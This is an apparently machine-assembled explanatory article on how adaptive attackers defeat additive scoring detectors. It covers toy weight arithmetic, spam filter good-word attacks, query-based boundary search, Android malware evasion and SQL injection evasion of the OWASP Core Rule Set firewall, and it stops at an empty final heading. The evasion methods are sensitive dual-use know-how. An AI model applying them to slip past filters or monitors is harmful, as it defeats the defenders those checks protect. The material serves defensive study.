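# How Hand-Weighted Heuristic Detectors Fail When Attackers Adapt to Them

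## What a hand-weighted detector is and what it means for an attacker to adapt

A hand-weighted detector is a security filter that checks an input for suspicious signs, adds up points for those it finds, and blocks the input if the total reaches a set threshold. People choose the points by judgement, and the points then stay fixed. Mail filters, web firewalls, intrusion alarms and filters for language-model prompts have all used this design or a similar one. Such a filter often does well against attacks collected in advance but badly against a person working to get past that particular filter. The points may be wrong, the signs may be easy to remove or fake, the filter may stay the same while attackers change their methods, or its responses may reveal too much. Each of these faults needs a different repair.

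### The sum and the threshold

Call each sign a signal. For an input x, signal sᵢ(x) is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent, and its weight wᵢ is the number of points it adds. Then

score(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

and the detector blocks x when score(x) ≥ T, where T is the threshold. Some detectors only flag the input for a person to look at, but the arithmetic is the same.

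A toy detector with four signals can show most of what can go wrong. Signal A weighs 5, B weighs 4, C weighs 3 and D weighs 2, and the detector blocks any input that scores at least 7. An attack that triggers all four signals scores 14, twice the threshold. No signal can block an input by itself. This is usually why detectors add signals together, since harmless inputs often trip single rules. Of the sixteen possible combinations of signals, nine reach the threshold. A with D and B with C both score exactly 7, so the detector blocks them, but B with D scores 6 and passes.

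A detector's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of attacks it catches (the rest is the miss rate), and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator has collected 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless inputs. Of the attacks, 40 score 14, 30 score 9, 20 score 7 and 10 score 5. Of the harmless inputs, 9,000 score 0, 700 score 2, 250 score 5, 40 score 7 and 10 score 9. At a threshold of 7, the detector catches 90% of the attacks and blocks 0.5% of the harmless inputs. At 5, it catches every attack, but false alarms rise to 3%. At 9, false alarms fall to 0.1%, but detection drops to 70%. Because the two groups' scores overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

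On a site where one input in ten thousand is an attack, a false positive rate of half a percent means about fifty wrongly blocked inputs for every attack that arrives, so operators feel steady pressure to raise the threshold.

Both rates also depend on which inputs the operator collected. The 90% was measured on those hundred attacks, which were all static, meaning that whoever prepared them did not take this detector into account. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on knowledge of the detector or on its outputs. If all hundred attackers found a way to succeed with only B and D present, each attack would score 6 and the detection rate would be zero, even though the detector had not changed.

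### Hand-set, fixed and known

Whether people set a detector's weights by hand, whether the weights stay fixed, and whether the attacker knows them are three separate properties, and a detector can have any one without the others. A bank's fraud team might set weights by hand and revise them every month. A company might train a neural network on millions of examples and then freeze it, so that its weights are fixed but not set by hand. In either case, the attacker may or may not know the weights.

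"Hand-weighted" here means that a detector's weights are set by hand and fixed, whether or not the attacker knows them. When an attacker defeats a detector whose weights are hand-set, fixed and public, the defeat alone does not show which of these properties allowed it. An experiment that replaces hand-set weights with learned ones, and keeps both sets fixed and known to the attacker, tests only the choice of weights.

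### Why crude weights are a reasonable idea

Adding up hand-set points has practical advantages. An analyst who reads about a new attack can write a signal for it and give it a weight the same day, with no examples to train on. Running the detector takes only a few pattern matches and an addition. When it blocks a customer's message, the operator can see which signals fired and how many points each one added, and can change one weight without changing the others. An auditor can check the same arithmetic by hand, which isn't possible for a large neural network.

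There is also good evidence for the idea, though it comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) compared weighted sums whose weights were fitted to data with "improper" ones, whose weights were chosen by intuition, set at random, or made equal for every predictor. The table gives correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows how the fitted weights did on cases outside the sample used to fit them.

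| Outcome to predict | Data | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students, 10 variables | .33 and .37 (two groups of judges) | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students, 3 variables | .19 | .48 | .38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat the fitted weights in two of the three data sets. Dawes and a colleague also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for each example, fixing only the direction in which each predictor counted. On average, these predicted about as well as formulas modelled on the judges' own decisions. Dawes explains that the problem has a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones produce almost the same output. The toy detector is similarly insensitive to its weights.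 If its four signals were independent and equally common, its score would correlate at about .95 with a plain count of how many fired.

Some of this depends on data being scarce, so it may not all carry over to security. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal ones, and the patients, with 78 per predictor, are the group where fitting was clearly better. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's summary that equal weights are likely to be just as accurate on new cases, which slightly overstates their accuracy. Dawes's result supports setting weights by hand for a new kind of attack with a dozen known examples, but probably not for ordinary spam, which has hundreds of thousands.

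A formula can get a high correlation by putting cases in roughly the right order. Dawes defended correlation as a measure on the ground that most social decisions pick the best few from a pool. But a filter has to decide about each input as it comes, so its threshold matters too. Despite the correlation of .95, a plain count that blocks at two signals would stop inputs with signals B and D or C and D, and the weighted toy detector lets both through.

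The most important assumption is that the cases do not react to the formula, which Dawes hardly needed to state. Dawes's formal condition is that higher values on each predictor go with higher values on the outcome, whatever the other predictors show. That is plausible for students whose grades are already on a transcript, but not for attackers once they learn that signal B counts 4 points against them. The competent ones then drop B, so it becomes a sign of a careless attacker.

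The article contains one case of people reacting to a tally. Dawes had proposed predicting a couple's happiness from their rate of lovemaking minus their rate of arguments. In a Texas study of 28 couples, the correlation was .81, compared with the .40 that Dawes's group had found in Oregon. Dawes suspected that the correlation was higher because the Texas couples rated their happiness after keeping count. One participant decided on a divorce after seeing the numbers. The couples' reaction brought the outcome closer to the formula's prediction, whereas an attacker's reaction makes the prediction less accurate.

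### SpamAssassin, and who sets its scores

The free mail filter SpamAssassin looks at first like a typical hand-weighted detector. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program tests a message against its rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. The default threshold is 5, which the developers call "quite aggressive"; they suggest 8 or 10 for an internet provider.

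The same page gives the example of a spam message that matched six rules but got through a system with a threshold of 9. A run of exclamation marks in the subject line added 0.65 points, a body with no plain-text version added 0.32, and the other four rules added 0.301 combined, for a total of about 1.3. The program wrote that total and the names of the rules into the message's header. An administrator can double the score for exclamation marks by editing one line, but that would have raised this message's total only to about 1.9.

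Most of the scores that come with the program, however, were set by an algorithm rather than by human judgement. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, the 2.x versions used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate sets of weights, and the 3.x versions used a perceptron, a very small neural network. Both look for the scores that give the fewest false alarms and misses on a large body of mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. One published version of Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* gives the target as roughly one false alarm per 2,500 legitimate messages, or 0.04%, at the default threshold.

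Developers still set the scores for awkward cases, such as very rare rules, manually or in isolated runs, and the file lists these scores in a separate block. Any rule without a score gets 1 point, which is Dawes's equal weighting by default. In a later version of the *SpamAssassin score file*, a developer cut the score of one rule for odd web addresses from as much as 2.8 points to 0.1, commenting that the rule was "performing terribly".

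The developers chose some of these hand-set scores with spammers' responses in mind. A domain can publish an SPF record, a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and a message that passes this check looks more trustworthy. SpamAssassin takes off only a thousandth of a point for it. In a comment beside the score, the developers say that a bigger reward would probably lead more spammers to set up valid records. They add that the penalties for an incorrect record are large, although the fitted penalties just below are all less than one point. Apache SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* tells whoever runs the fitting to look first for unfamiliar rules that match a lot of legitimate mail, because these could be easy to forge.

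The scores also change. In *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, the developer John Hardin (2026) describes a job that starts every night at 02:25 UTC and refits them from results that contributors send in. Unlike setting weights by hand, this refitting requires a minimum amount of data. On 11 April 2026 the job stopped because it had results for only 66,682 of the 100,000 legitimate messages it needed. No update went out that night, which also held back bug fixes that were waiting.

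SpamAssassin's weights are mostly learned, change often, and are public to three decimal places. Like the toy detector, it adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, but the two have little else in common. The Core Rule Set for web firewalls is closer to a hand-weighted detector.

### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can adapt depends on what they can find out about the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for language models, sets out three levels of access. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a fourth, in which the attacker cannot query the target.

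An attacker who knows the detector's signals, weights and threshold has what researchers call white-box access, and can calculate any attack's score without sending anything.

With score feedback, the attacker can submit inputs and read the total, which is nearly as good as knowing the weights. The full attack scores 14. Without A it scores 9, so A must be worth 5, and three more submissions give the other weights.

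Decision feedback, where the attacker sees only "blocked" or "passed", tells the attacker much less. The attack still scores between 9 and 12 after any one signal is removed, so the same four experiments all return "blocked". The attacker has to remove signals in combination. This is manageable with four signals, which have only sixteen combinations, but with hundreds of rules the gap between the two kinds of feedback can be large.

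An attacker with no access to a detector has to practise on a substitute and hope that the results transfer to the real target. SpamAssassin is free to download, and a downloaded copy is a very good substitute for a site's filter. Only the site's own adjustments stay hidden, and an attacker who has a mailbox there and can read the headers can begin to work out even those. The headers list the rules each message matched, which makes the filter easy to explain but also gives the attacker feedback on the score.

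Researchers disagree about which level is realistic. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attacks that need only the ordinary interface as the most practical, while *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes attacks made without any queries to the classifier that way. The answer surely varies with the product. A sender can see at once that a web firewall blocked a request if it returns an error page, but gets no such notice when a mail filter files a message under spam.

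*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* also splits knowledge of a learned classifier into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. A hand-weighted detector has no training data or learning algorithm, so its owner can hide only the signals, the weights and the threshold. NIST lists two common assumptions about attackers with partial knowledge: that they know the features, and that they have data distributed like the training data. It says the first is important in fields such as cybersecurity, where developers extract features before they train a model. According to NIST, researchers had shown by 2004 that attackers could fool spam filters that used weighted sums.

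Security engineers normally plan for an attacker who knows how the system works. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) traces this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In the modern form, all the security of a cipher lies in its key, and the designer treats everything else as public. The principle does not require anyone to publish a design, and people disagree about whether keeping a detector's weights secret helps.

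In a hand-weighted detector, only the weights and the threshold could serve as the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, since the signals are part of the design. They make a poor key, because Kerckhoffs's third rule was that a key must be easy to change, and the weights are fixed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, allows a defender to keep some limited information secret, provided an attacker cannot learn any of it by querying the system. The toy detector's weights fail this condition if it reports its score, because an attacker can then work out all four from five submissions.

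## How an attacker gets under a known threshold

For an attacker who knows a detector's signals, weights and threshold, evasion is an optimisation problem. Removing signal i costs the attacker cᵢ, in effort or in damage to the attack. Let rᵢ be 1 if the attacker removes signal i and 0 if it stays. An attacker whose input starts with every signal present wants to minimise

c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

subject to

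w₁(1 − r₁) + w₂(1 − r₂) + … + wₙ(1 − rₙ) < T

and to the attack still doing its job. This last requirement is the working-attack constraint. A fraudster could get almost any email past a filter by deleting the request for money, but the email would then earn nothing.

### The cheapest evasion

Suppose that removing signals A, B, C and D from the toy detector's full attack costs 4, 1, 1 and 2. Their weights are still 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the threshold is still 7, so the attacker has to shed at least 8 of the 14 points. Seven of the sixteen combinations pass:

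| Signals left | Score | Signals removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | B, C, D | 4 |
| B, D | 6 | A, C | 5 |
| C, D | 5 | A, B | 5 |
| D | 2 | A, B, C | 6 |
| B | 4 | A, C, D | 7 |
| C | 3 | A, B, D | 7 |
| none | 0 | A, B, C, D | 8 |

The lowest-cost evasion removes B, C and D and leaves A, the heaviest signal, firing. Starting with A because it carries the most points would bring the total cost to at least 5. Choosing signals by points per unit of cost also misses the lowest-cost evasion. B and C rank highest on that measure, but removing both leaves a score of exactly 7, which the detector still blocks. A ranks next, and removing it too brings the total cost to 6.

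An analyst gives A 5 points because A is strong evidence of an attack, but the score doesn't reflect how hard A is to remove. B has nearly as much weight and takes a quarter of the effort to remove. Raising A's weight to 6 would change nothing, since an input with only A would still pass. At 7, A alone would be enough to block an input, but the minimum effort needed to evade the detector would rise only to 5, and the detector would block every harmless input that contains A. Lowering the threshold to 5 does more, because it raises the minimum effort to 6. With the invented traffic figures used earlier, it also raises false alarms from 0.5% to 3%.

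Heavily weighted signals can also be easy to remove in practice. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied detectors for malicious PDF files. They note that features strongly correlated with malice, such as whether the file names an author, often reflect the attacker's laziness and are easy to change. They call a feature "conserved" if changing it alone would break the attack, as with the entry that holds a file's malicious script. Standard statistical selection did not identify the conserved features, some of which are also common in harmless files.

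*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) assigns an infinite removal cost to any feature the attacker must keep. If the toy attack cannot work without A, the lowest-cost evasion stays the same, because it keeps A anyway. If the attack needs both A and B, those two alone score 9, so removing other signals will not help. A detector is therefore certain to catch any attack whose indispensable signals reach the threshold by themselves, but only if it has no negative weights and the attacker cannot hide those signals from it.

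### Adding reassuring signals

Many filters subtract points for signs that an input is legitimate, so an attacker can leave suspicious signals in place and add reassuring ones. If the toy detector had a fifth signal, E, worth −4 and costing 1 to add, an attacker could add E and remove B to score 6 at a cost of 2, half the previous minimum. The attack that needs both A and B could now get through as well, at a cost of 4, by dropping C and D and adding E. SpamAssassin's developers avoided this kind of opening by giving a valid SPF record only a thousandth of a point.

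Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this works against filters that score words. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 user-labelled Hotmail messages. The naive Bayes filter weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter fits all the weights together to separate the two kinds of message. Both compare a weighted sum with a threshold, which the researchers set so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed part of that high rate to users' labelling mistakes.

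Some of the simulated spammers had no access to the filter and had to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words backfired. Real spammers were already padding their messages this way, so the filters had learned to treat the average dictionary word as a sign of spam. Common English words helped a little, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get a typical blocked message through. The best guesses were words that were much more frequent in news articles or Usenet posts than in spam.

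Other simulated spammers could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them. They found a message that the filter only just blocked, then added dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that got the message through had a negative weight. A longer procedure also compared these words with suspicious ones to find the ones with the most negative weights. The table shows how many added words were needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

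| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from word frequencies | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but it was much easier to beat by sending test messages. On a scale where −1 is enough to get the median blocked message through, the word that most lowered its spam score was worth −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a spammer needed to find only a few such words. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for someone sending 10 million emails, but 10,000 possibly too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

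Both filters failed because they gave negative weights to signals a spammer could easily add, and they stayed the same while the spammer tested them and used the results. Setting weights by hand was not the cause, since both filters had learned weights. Before retraining, the attacks reduced blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%, depending on the filter and the word list. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on disguised messages, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. However, the spammers in this test kept using their old word lists instead of searching for new words that would fool the retrained filters.

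A designer can also build a detector that never lowers its score for reassuring signs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) identifies two ways to make a detector robust. The first is to use only features that are hard for the attacker to modify. The second is to use features that the attacker can only increase, with a monotonic score, meaning one that never falls when those features increase. The toy detector without E is monotonic, so padding the attack cannot lower its total.

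*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a monotone malware detector often performs significantly worse on unmodified files because it cannot count harmless features as evidence that a file is safe. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false alarms and an average drop of 13% in its detection rate. Hand-weighted detectors may lose less accuracy, since many of them never had negative weights.

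### Dalvi's game between classifier and adversary

A defender who retrains after each attack always lags behind the attacker. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to work out the defender's reply in advance by treating spam filtering as a game. The classifier gains points for correct decisions and loses them for wrong ones, with a penalty for false alarms 10, 100 or 1,000 times as large as for misses. The adversary gains 20 points for every spam message that gets through and loses points for each change, so it leaves a message alone if any disguise would lose it more than 20. An attacker who gained only 3 points from evading the toy detector would give up, because evasion loses at least 4. The defender can therefore win by making the attacker lose more from evasion than it gains, even if evasion remains possible.

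Dalvi and colleagues fixed an order of play. The classifier trains on untouched mail, the adversary computes its best disguise against that classifier, and the classifier then adjusts to that disguise. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the adversary knows the original classifier completely. Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but there are too many possible classifiers for this to be practical. Even the toy detector's four signals allow 65,536 rules for which combinations to block.

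The attacker solves the minimisation problem set out at the start of this section, extended to features with several possible values. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but it is often easy in practice. If the weights are whole numbers, the attacker can consider one signal at a time and fill in a table of the easiest way to shed one point, two points and so on. For the toy detector, with 4 signals and 8 points, the table has 32 entries. When all changes are equally hard to make, the attacker can just start with the ones that lower the score most.

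The classifier's response is harder to compute. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that an optimal adversary would have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. In the toy example, the easiest evasion leaves only A. A defender who reasoned this way would treat A alone as more suspicious than its score of 5 suggests. They might reasonably block it while letting B and D through with a score of 6, which no fixed threshold on the original score can do.

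Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for false alarms, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, the filter missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and had no false alarms. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

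The recovery from 481 misses to 93 depends on the adversary behaving exactly as the classifier's model predicts. The adversary assumed it still faced the ordinary filter, while the classifier was given the adversary's costs, budget and method. When the game continued and the adversary built a new model of the filter each round, the classifier's payoff swung back and forth between two values. Spammers added a set of good words, which the next filter learned to associate with spam. The spammers then dropped those words, and the filter after that again treated them as signs of legitimate mail.

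### Finding the boundary from yes-or-no answers

Few real attackers have the complete knowledge that this game gives them. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead assumes an attacker who knows which features the filter looks at but not their weights. The attacker can submit any combination of features and see only whether it passes, and starts with one input that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker also has an ideal input in mind, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and tries to find a passing input whose distance from that ideal is close to the minimum possible, without the number of submissions growing exponentially as features are added.

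The attacker begins the search by changing the blocked input into the passing one, a single feature at a time. At some step the detector's result must switch from blocked to passing, and the feature changed at that step must have a nonzero weight. The direction in which that feature changed shows whether its weight is positive or negative. This takes at most one submission per feature.

If the features vary continuously, the attacker adjusts the one just found until the input sits almost exactly on the boundary. Each submission halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten narrow it about a thousandfold. The attacker then changes each of the other features in turn and measures how much it must change before the detector's answer does. A feature with a large weight needs only a small change, so these distances give the relative weights. Finally, the attacker returns to the ideal input and changes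 only the feature with the highest weight relative to what the attacker loses by changing it, until the input passes.

Lowd and Meek proved that this method finds an input whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and the attacker can make ε as small as desired by submitting more inputs. The proof covers any linear cost, in which each feature has its own fixed positive cost per unit of change. Changing one feature is enough because continuous features in this model have no limit, so the attacker can keep changing whichever one lowers the score most for its cost. In the toy detector, by contrast, an attacker can remove B only once.

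Yes-or-no features make the search much harder. Lowd and Meek showed that deciding whether a given feature can ever change the answer is NP-complete, even for an attacker who has the weights. But they found a useful method for the case where every change is equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker starts from a passing input and tries to bring it closer to the ideal, either by undoing one change or by undoing two and making a different one. The attacker keeps any step that leaves the input passing, and stops when no such step remains.

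On the toy detector, the attacker could start from an input with all four signals removed. Restoring A gives a score of 5, which passes. Also restoring any one of B, C or D makes the input fail. The attacker then removes A again and tries restoring two of the others instead. B and C together score 7 and fail, but B and D score 6 and pass. After six submissions, the attacker has an evasion that removes only A and C, and any evasion requires at least two removals.

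This method never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. If another disguise used fewer than half as many, its most helpful change would lower the score by more than the attacker's two weakest changes combined, and the search would already have replaced those two with it. This guarantee holds only when every change takes the same effort. With the toy effort values of 4, 1, 1 and 2, removing A and C takes 5, which is close to the true minimum of 4. If removing A took 40, removing A and C would take 41, while removing B, C and D would still take 4.

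Lowd and Meek also tried the yes-or-no method on spam filters trained from the same Hotmail data, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. The disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the optimum in the median run, and 50% more in the worst. With a list of 23,000 words, the median number of submissions was 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With lists of 1,000 words, the median was between 9,000 and 25,000. The slowest run of all took about 6.5 million. These figures exclude runs that couldn't start because no change to the words in the message bodies flipped the filter's answer. That happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. If the attacker could see the filter's score, they would need only about one submission per word.

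Nelson and colleagues later showed that an attacker can find a passing input close to the one they want to send without reconstructing the boundary or learning most of the weights. For linear detectors, their methods need fewer submissions than the earlier method for continuous features. The methods also work when either the blocked inputs or the passing ones form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Like the earlier work, they assume that the detector stays fixed during the search and that the attacker knows the features and can submit any point in the feature space.

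### Where the theory overstates the attacker

Lowd and Meek acknowledge that letting the attacker choose signals directly is an idealisation. A real attacker edits an email, a program or a web request, and the detector extracts the signals from it. One line of code may trigger both B and C, in which case the attacker cannot remove or even test them separately. Disguising one signal may also trigger another. In the toy example, the easiest evasion leaves a score of 5, but if the edit triggers another signal worth 2, the score returns to 7.

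Pierazzi and colleagues formally define the conditions a real attack must meet. The attacker must have edits available that leave the input doing what it did before. The edited input must also look plausible to a person who inspects it and survive any cleaning before detection, such as the removal of unused code. They call the unintended changes that come with an edit "side-effect features", and these can move the score in either direction. They prove that a real evasion exists only if the feature-by-feature calculation has a solution. A solution guarantees a real evasion if the attacker can make edits that set the features to any values the solution requires, which is seldom possible with software.

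Training a detector against an idealised attacker, who changes features directly, may not prepare it for one who has to produce working files. Tong and colleagues tested a PDF detector called SL2013 against a program that rewrites malicious files and checks that they still work. The original detector withstood the program on 16% of the test files. It withstood 62% after retraining against the idealised attacker and 96% after retraining on the program's own output. Retraining against the idealised attacker worked well enough for detectors that looked at a file's content instead of its structure. For structural detectors, it worked much better once the researchers barred the attacker from changing the conserved features.

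The idealisation can also overstate the attacker's work if one edit removes both B and C. Pierazzi and colleagues found that attackers had to change more features to evade a detector with more evenly spread weights, but that this required little extra change to the app itself.

Their own attack stayed within these limits. It targeted DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up learned weights for yes-or-no features, and the researchers had full knowledge of the detector. They only added code, which they took from harmless apps and arranged so that it would never run. Some of this code also contained suspicious features, so they discarded any fragment that raised the score overall. Except where their software tools crashed, they produced an undetected version of every malicious app that DREBIN had caught, usually in under two minutes.

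The attacker in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) had much less to work with. It could only add harmless code, saw only whether the target labelled an app malicious, and had 20 submissions per app. It was trained beforehand against a substitute detector that used different training data. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, the attacker got 99.1% of malicious apps past a linear detector. Ranking the code fragments by how far each one lowered the substitute's score worked equally well, and even choosing fragments at random succeeded 74% of the time. Against a random forest, which combines many decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, the ranking method succeeded 66% of the time and the trained attacker 93%. Across all pairings of substitute and target, many of them poorly matched, the trained attacker's average success rate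 was 78.8%.

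## Web firewall scoring under attack, with hand-set and learned weights

A web firewall inspects requests to a website before the site handles them. Many firewalls take their rules from the Core Rule Set, a free collection that OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes for programs such as ModSecurity and Coraza. *An Adaptive Rule-Based Engine for Application-Layer Security* (Cujbă, Chiru and colleagues, 2026) calls ModSecurity with these rules the de facto open-source standard. The internet company Cloudflare also offers the rules to its customers. Experts choose each rule's weight, which is the number of points it adds to a request's score, and anyone can read the weights. Researchers have tested how much the weights matter by changing only the weights in the Core Rule Set and mounting a new attack on each version.

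Their attacks were SQL injections. Many websites paste what a visitor types into a command in SQL, the usual language for databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types fragments of SQL, and the database runs them as part of the command. This can reveal or alter data the attacker should not be able to reach.

### Points, threshold and paranoia levels

Each rule looks for a pattern, and a match adds points according to the rule's severity. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* lists default scores of 5 for "critical", 4 for "error", 3 for "warning" and 2 for "notice". The firewall then compares the total with a threshold, as the toy detector does. The project recommends a threshold of 5.

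At that threshold, one critical match is enough to block a request, while lesser matches block it only in combination. An attacker therefore has to avoid matching any critical rule. The project says that an SQL injection can easily score 15, 20 or more, because over 50 rules cover it, while a rarer attack might match only one rule and score 5. Raising the threshold would let the rarer attack through. Even so, operators commonly introduce the rules with a threshold as high as 10,000, which blocks practically nothing, and lower it as they deal with false alarms.

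The points reflect a rule's severity, which experts set by judging how much harm the attack could do, as Floris, Scano and colleagues (2025) explain in *ModSec-AdvLearn*. The toy detector's weights instead measured how strongly a match suggests an attack. A pattern that often turns up in harmless requests could still carry 5 points because the attack it describes would be disastrous.

Operators also choose one of four "paranoia levels", which set how many rules are active. Each level includes all the rules from the levels below it. According to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, level 1 should hardly ever cause a false alarm, level 2 suits a site such as an online shop, level 3 is for online banking, and level 4 is for an organisation's "crown jewels". False alarms increase with each level. Operators reduce them by writing exclusions, which switch off a rule for a particular page or form field,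 and at level 4 this can take many weeks. The project warns that blocking requests at a high level without this tuning is very risky.

### Scanners and human attackers

The default level does fairly well against attacks that weren't adapted to it. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), researchers ran a commercial scanner against a practice website behind ModSecurity at level 1. The firewall missed 109 of the scanner's 901 SQL injections, a detection rate of 87.9%.

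People have deliberately evaded the rules for years. In 2011 the ModSecurity team put the rules in front of four demonstration websites and invited the public to extract data from the databases without setting off an alert. More than 650 people took part, counted by internet address, and LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge* describes nine successful evasions. The winners needed an average of 433 requests and 72 hours, with minimums of 118 requests and 10 hours.

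These averages exclude everyone who failed, so they understate the work an ordinary attacker would face. The winners also had decision feedback, because a banner appeared on the page whenever the firewall detected something. Many had practised on a public demonstration page for the rules. TaoSecurity's *SQL Injection Challenge and Time-Based Security* (2011) treats the ten hours as the time a security team has to notice an attack and respond, and calls this "a tall order".

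Different weights would probably not have stopped the nine evasions. In one case the organisers had forgotten to switch on the relevant rule file. In another, the attack was in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, and the rules did not inspect cookies. Most of the other winners rewrote the query so that the patterns no longer matched, and a rule that doesn't match adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight. The organisers changed the rules as entries came in, and a change made in response to an earlier entry forced one contestant to find a new method.

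The project's developers do not claim to have fixed this weakness since then. In OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program* (2023), a developer who sorted through 175 reports from outsiders has "no doubt" that a well-crafted injection can get past the rules.

### An automated attack on the hand-set weights

Floris and colleagues replaced the human contestants with a search program so they could attack many versions of the firewall in the same way. They used version 4.0.0 of the Core Rule Set and switched on only its 62 SQL injection rules.

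The researchers used two datasets. In the generated set, a program wrote the harmless database queries by following a restricted grammar. In the traffic set, the harmless examples were web requests from real sites. The attacks in both came largely from security testing tools. The researchers tested each version of the firewall on 2,000 attacks from each set, along with 2,000 harmless examples from the generated set and 5,000 from the traffic set. For each test, they set the threshold so that the firewall blocked 1% of the harmless examples. This makes the comparison fair, but the results do not show how the firewall performs at the recommended threshold of 5.

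The search program was WAF-A-MoLE (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020). It starts from an injection that the firewall catches and makes random edits of seven kinds, such as changing capital letters. All seven change how the query is written without changing what the database does with it, so the edited injection should still work as an attack. The program submits the edited versions to the firewall, discards any edit that doesn't lower the score, and continues from the version with the lowest score so far. It keeps earlier versions in a queue so that it can return to them if it reaches a dead end. Floris and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 queries for each attack.

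The attacker can therefore see the firewall's scores, which a visitor to a real site normally could not. This assumption is still realistic for the hand-set weights, because anyone can install the Core Rule Set and read the scores on their own machine. It is less realistic for weights that a site has learned from its own traffic and kept private.

The table shows how many attacks the hand-set weights caught, before and after the search program adapted the attacks.

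| Paranoia level | Generated set, static | Generated set, adapted | Traffic set, static | Traffic set, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.85% | 34.25% | 92.80% | 59.50% |
| 2 | 66.82% | 45.86% | 85.22% | 42.12% |
| 3 | 61.00% | 39.12% | 75.71% | 31.07% |
| 4 | 61.00% | 39.12% | 75.71% | 30.85% |

In their discussion, Floris and colleagues say that detection of adapted attacks on the traffic set is about 58% for levels 3 and 4, but their results table gives 31.07% and 30.85%. They also describe rates below 50% as worse than random guessing, which is wrong because a filter that blocked 1% of requests at random would catch 1% of attacks.

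On the traffic set, switching on more rules made the firewall worse because of the 1% limit on false alarms. Suppose that at level 1 only 5 of 1,000 harmless requests match a rule, so a threshold of 5 is safe. At level 4, the stricter rules match more harmless requests, and 30 of the 1,000 now score 10. To stay within the limit, the operator has to raise the threshold above 10. An attack that scores 10 from two critical rules, and matches none of the new ones, was blocked before and now gets through. The higher threshold also helps an adaptive attacker whose injection matches four critical rules, who now has to avoid matching only two of them instead of all four.

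An operator who had spent weeks writing exclusions would not need to raise the threshold as much. Floris and colleagues tested the rules unmodified, so their level 4 results come from a setup that the project advises against.

### The same rules with learned weights

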